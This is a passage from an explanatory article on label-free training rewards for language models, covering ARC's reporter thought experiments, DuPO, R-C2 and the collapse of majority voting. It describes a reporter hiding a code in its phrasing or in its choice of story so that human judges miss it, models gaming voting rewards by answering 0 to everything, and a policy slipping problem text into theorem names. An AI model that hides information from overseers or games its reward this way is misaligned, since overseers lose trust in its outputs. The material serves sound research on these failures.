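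3. The reporter earns a reward if the guess is close.

This seems to favor honesty. Suppose the camera shows the diamond in two equally likely situations, one where it is safe and one where a thief has taken it. The human simulator outputs "yes" in both, which gives the second model no information about which situation occurred. The direct translator outputs "yes" when the diamond is safe and "no" when it has been taken, which provides one bit.

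In ARC's first counterexample, a reporter can hide information in its phrasing. It could say "Yes" when the diamond is safe and "Yes, it is" when the diamond is gone. The second model can still tell from the wording whether the diamond is safe, but a person reads both answers as yes.

A reporter could also hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose someone tampers with the camera in 1 percent of cases. The honest answer to "Did anyone tamper with the camera?" is nearly always no, so it carries only 0.08 bits on average. If the reporter instead used "yes" and "no" to signal whether some activation was above or below its median, each answer would carry a full bit, and the reward could favor this code over honest answers.

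Some proposals tried to prevent this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring the answers to different questions to be consistent. ARC's harder counterexample is a reporter that encodes the information in which complete, consistent story it picks from the many that fit the video. For instance, it could make up events on the dark side of the moon without contradicting its other answers. Leaving out irrelevant questions would solve that case, but a possible break-in also has many unseen details, including whether it happened at all.

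Finding a consistent story that also encodes the right information might take too much computation. ARC therefore treats the harder counterexample as an additional pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that could fail only under this assumption. ARC rejects a proposal if a single conceivable case breaks it, so its argument shows that the reward does not guarantee honesty, but not how often trained reporters would hide information. In the 2026 tests of activation explanations, codes appeared in some small models, but false statements also reconstructed well without any sign of a code.

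ARC rejects two other substitutes for a human judge. One is to reward answers that help a person predict the rest of the video, but this favors the human simulator, whose answers assume that the world works as the person expects. The other is to train several reporters and require them to agree. This helps only if some of them are honest, because human simulators can also agree with one another.

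### Recovering a hidden number

The evidence is more encouraging for ordinary tasks. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026; first posted in August 2025) adapted the round trip to mathematics. An answer rarely contains enough information to rebuild a whole problem. For example, 8 could be the total of three red balls and five blue ones, or the result of 10 − 2. DuPO therefore hides one number in the problem and supplies the rest.

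1. A program replaces a number in the problem with a variable.
2. The model solves the original problem 16 times.
3. For each answer, the same model reads the altered problem and the answer, and works out the hidden number.
4. The answer earns a reward if this number is correct, and GRPO trains the model.

One problem describes a triangle whose circumscribed circle has a radius of 13 and whose inscribed circle has a radius of 6, and asks for the product of two sides. Under the problem's conditions, the product is six times the product of the two radii, or 6 × 13 × 6 = 468. Dividing 468 by 6 × 6 gives back the radius of 13. When that radius was hidden, the model recovered it 69.1 percent of the time from the correct answer, 468, and never from the wrong answers 108 and 312.

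However, a model that mistakenly used 4 in the formula would calculate 4 × 13 × 6 = 312, then divide 312 by 4 × 6 and recover 13. Like the weekday swap, this error would earn the full reward because it cancels on the way back. The tested model did not make this mistake, but the reward could not have corrected it.

Many altered problems make poor tests, for instance because the hidden number doesn't affect the answer. DuPO started with about 1.06 million altered problems and used two models to write sample answers to the originals. It kept an altered problem only if exactly one of the sampled answers led back to the hidden number. This filter needs no human labels, but it doesn't check whether the surviving answer is correct. Without the filter, the trained Qwen3-4B averaged 79.3 percent on three contests instead of 84.7.

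The table gives the percentage of contest problems solved before and after training.

| Model | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.5 → 72.5 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.0 → 90.0 | 56.7 → 63.3 | 36.7 → 40.0 | 20.0 → 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0 → 97.5 | 70.0 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 40.0 → 46.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 95.0 → 97.5 | 83.3 → 83.3 | 73.3 → 90.0 | 56.7 → 66.7 |

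Each contest has only 30 or 40 problems. The paper describes each score as an average over 32 responses per problem, yet every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems solved. If the scores count each problem once, Qwen3-4B's gain amounts to eight problems out of 130.

A comparison with training on true answers is better evidence that DuPO's reward can replace labels. For this comparison, She and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems, once with DuPO's reward and once with a reward for matching the known answer. Both trained models reached about 35 percent accuracy after 600 steps. The filter had selected problems that suit DuPO, but training with true answers on a different dataset gave a similar result.

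DuPO can also choose among answers without training. When Qwen3-4B tried each backward problem eight times and kept the answer that most often led to the hidden number, its average on the two AIME contests rose from 68.4 to 77.7 percent.

The method also improved a translation model. Across 756 language pairs, its average score on COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, rose from 87.0 to 89.1. Human experts rated the trained model about as highly as GPT-4o, but they did not rate the model as it was before training, so their ratings don't show how much round-trip training helped. Like BLEU, the reward still gives paraphrases low scores. One Chinese translation of "As knowledge of Greek declined" came back as "As understanding of the Greek language gradually fades", which scored only 16 out of 100. The paper calls this a drift in meaning.

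The paper leaves open-ended tasks to future work. For creative writing, it suggests hiding part of the instruction, such as the theme or tone, and recovering it from the story. But a reader can recognize a gloomy tone in a bad story as easily as in a good one.

### Agreement between text and images

A model may answer a question about a web page differently depending on whether it sees a screenshot or reads the page's code. *R-C2* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements for training.

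1. The method starts from a candidate answer, such as the name of a product on the page.
2. The model writes two questions that should lead to this answer, one from the image and one from the text.
3. It answers both questions from the image and again from the text, which gives four answers.
4. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the candidate and 0 if it doesn't.

On a set of science questions, using all four paths gave 76.7 percent accuracy from text and 83.3 percent from images. Using only the paths that stay within one format gave 74.0 and 81.7 percent, so comparing between formats added 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points.

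The model writes all the questions before training starts, and training changes only how it answers them, so it can't learn to write questions that give the answer away. This also makes the method similar to back-translation, with a machine-made question as the input and the candidate answer as the target. The source of the candidate answers matters because the model is trained to produce them.

Across seven datasets, R-C2 raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 65.5 to 70.3 percent with text and from 76.7 to 79.5 percent with images. Majority voting, which treats the model's most common answer as correct, reached 68.8 and 77.7 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, R-C2's lead over voting was only about half a point.

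Zhang and colleagues also report results for two of the datasets when the candidates come from the model itself. The next table shows accuracy averaged over text and images.

| Training of the 3B model | Everyday photographs (A-OKVQA) | Shopping pages (VWA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 66.0 |
| Majority vote | 81.0 | 68.9 |
| R-C2, model's own answers | 79.5 | 70.1 |
| R-C2, dataset's reference answers | 82.0 | 70.8 |

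The paper's main results for these datasets match the last row. R-C2 used reference answers from labeled data, but not their pairing with questions. Without those answers, it did worse than voting on the photographs but better than voting on the shopping pages.

Short answers also make a round trip easy to pass. Given a diagram of particles in two samples and the candidate answer "B", the model generated a question about which sample had more "compound X" after 24 hours of incubation. The diagram shows the particles' mass and speed, so the question makes no sense, but guessing between the two samples would still return "B" half the time.

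### When votes and confidence stop working

Majority voting is the most common reward that doesn't require labels. The model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used this reward in reinforcement learning, on the expectation that it would keep helping as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single answer.

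If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time, voting favors the right answer. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 percent of the time, voting favors that one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a reward based on such voting, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

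Training can also lead a model to give the same answer to unrelated questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from step 846 of a run with Qwen2.5-3B. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 after finding the maximum speed of a wheel. Every sampled answer was 0, so they all earned the full reward.

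Other experiments show the same pattern. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared voting with training on true answers and found that the model's answers converged much faster under voting, without a matching gain in accuracy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), using 16 or more samples per question made voting collapse sooner. Rewards based on low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the output, behaved similarly. A reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's word probabilities are from uniform, did not collapse but hardly improved the model.

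*Co-rewarding* (2025) rewarded agreement between a model's answers to a question and to a rephrased version of it, an idea similar to R-C2's two formats. This made results more stable, and accuracy held up in runs where it fell sharply under ordinary voting. But a model that answered 0 to everything would also agree with itself on rephrased questions, so the reward does not rule out that collapse.

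*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to links between problems. An update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. Removing the direction of change that the problems shared prevented this form of collapse, and restoring that direction brought the collapse back. In a neural network, however, the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works.

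Some of these problems do not carry over to reconstruction. Giving the same output for every input earns no extra reward, because the output then contains no information about which input it came from. Training also cannot change the photograph or hidden number that a reconstruction has to match, whereas under voting a model can raise its reward by becoming more confident in its existing answers.

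Shared mistakes carry over into the consensus. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that consensus gives no independent guarantee of correctness, even with safeguards against collapse. Having one model both solve a problem and work backward from the answer gives no such guarantee either, as the wrong triangle formula shows. A separate, frozen reconstructor reduces this risk but may have errors of its own that the policy can exploit.

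Links between problems may also matter for reconstruction, since a policy can learn a trick on one input and then use it on others. In the Lean experiment, the trained policy put the opening words of several problems into theorem names. The experiments on collective collapse tested voting, so they don't show how quickly such tricks spread in reconstruction.

Reconstruction runs have also been short. The supplement to *R-C2* (2026) sets a limit of 100 steps, and DuPO's comparison with true answers ended at step 600. Neither run collapsed, but runs this short are only modest evidence that longer ones would be safe.

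### Where people already take part

Researchers often call these methods "label-free" because no person scores the outputs during training. People still contribute in many other ways.

| Part of the system | Human contribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text and captions that give words their ordinary meanings | Stable Diffusion 3 learned from captioned pictures before it served as CycleCap's reconstructor |
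| Warm start | Labeled pairs or a prompt that sets the style | Xia and colleagues began with human translations; Anthropic's team wrote the prompt for Claude's summaries |
| Training inputs | Choosing and filtering the material | DuPO's developers decided which numbers a program could hide |
| Reconstructor | Choosing which model to use and whether to freeze it | Laban and colleagues froze their scoring models to stop them from cheating together |
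| Similarity measure | Ratings, or a judgment about which differences matter | BLEURT learned from people's ratings of sentences |
| Extra rules | Penalties for bad habits | Laban and colleagues penalized summaries that reused one sentence pattern |
| Stopping point | Data for deciding which version to keep | R-C2 used a validation set to choose a model and stop early |
| Final evaluation | Reference answers or ratings | Bilingual raters compared Microsoft's English translations with the Chinese |

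Some of these contributions require little human work per example. People wrote the pretraining text for other purposes, and one similarity measure can score millions of outputs. But without these contributions, the reward could not distinguish a correct translation from a consistent relabeling.

If the reward keeps rising after the outputs start getting worse, a developer needs another measure to decide when to stop training. A validation set with correct answers provides one, even if the reward never uses those answers.

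ARC's theoretical work depends on human judgment too. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, so people decide whether a reporter in a thought experiment has hidden something it knew.

### Checking a sample

A mixed design would use the round trip for most of the training signal and have people check a small share of the outputs. The best measured saving is in labeled data rather than human checking. In French-to-English translation, dual learning with a tenth of the sentence pairs matched supervised training on the full set.

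People have also checked small samples by hand to test automatic scores. For *The Summary Loop*, the first author read 200 summaries, so the share found to contradict their articles has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. In the study of unspoken test awareness, two researchers checked a sample of a language model's judgments and left the rest to the model. Neither study measured how much human work such checks would save if people repeated them throughout training.

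Simple arithmetic gives an idea. If a fraction e of outputs contain a certain error, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If an error occurs in 2 percent of outputs, checking 150 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding it. For CycleCap's 83,000 photographs, this would mean checking fewer than one caption in 500. Rare errors, such as a missing "not" in a drug warning, require far more checks. If an error occurs in one output out of 10,000, a 95 percent chance of finding it requires about 30,000 checks.

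People could first check cases where independent systems disagree. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a practical precaution, training many different reporters and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. Under majority voting, a single reporter that detected the theft would be outvoted. The suggestion works only if nobody rewards the reporters for raising alarms or disagreeing. For round trips, Dingeto's independent reconstructor could similarly flag outputs that only the original reconstructor can decode, though it would miss false statements that help both reconstructors.

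All of these checks assume that a person can recognize an error. A person can compare a caption with its photograph, or a translation with its source. But if a reporter's answer that the diamond is safe is false and still matches the video, a person who checks it will mark it correct, however many such answers the sample contains.
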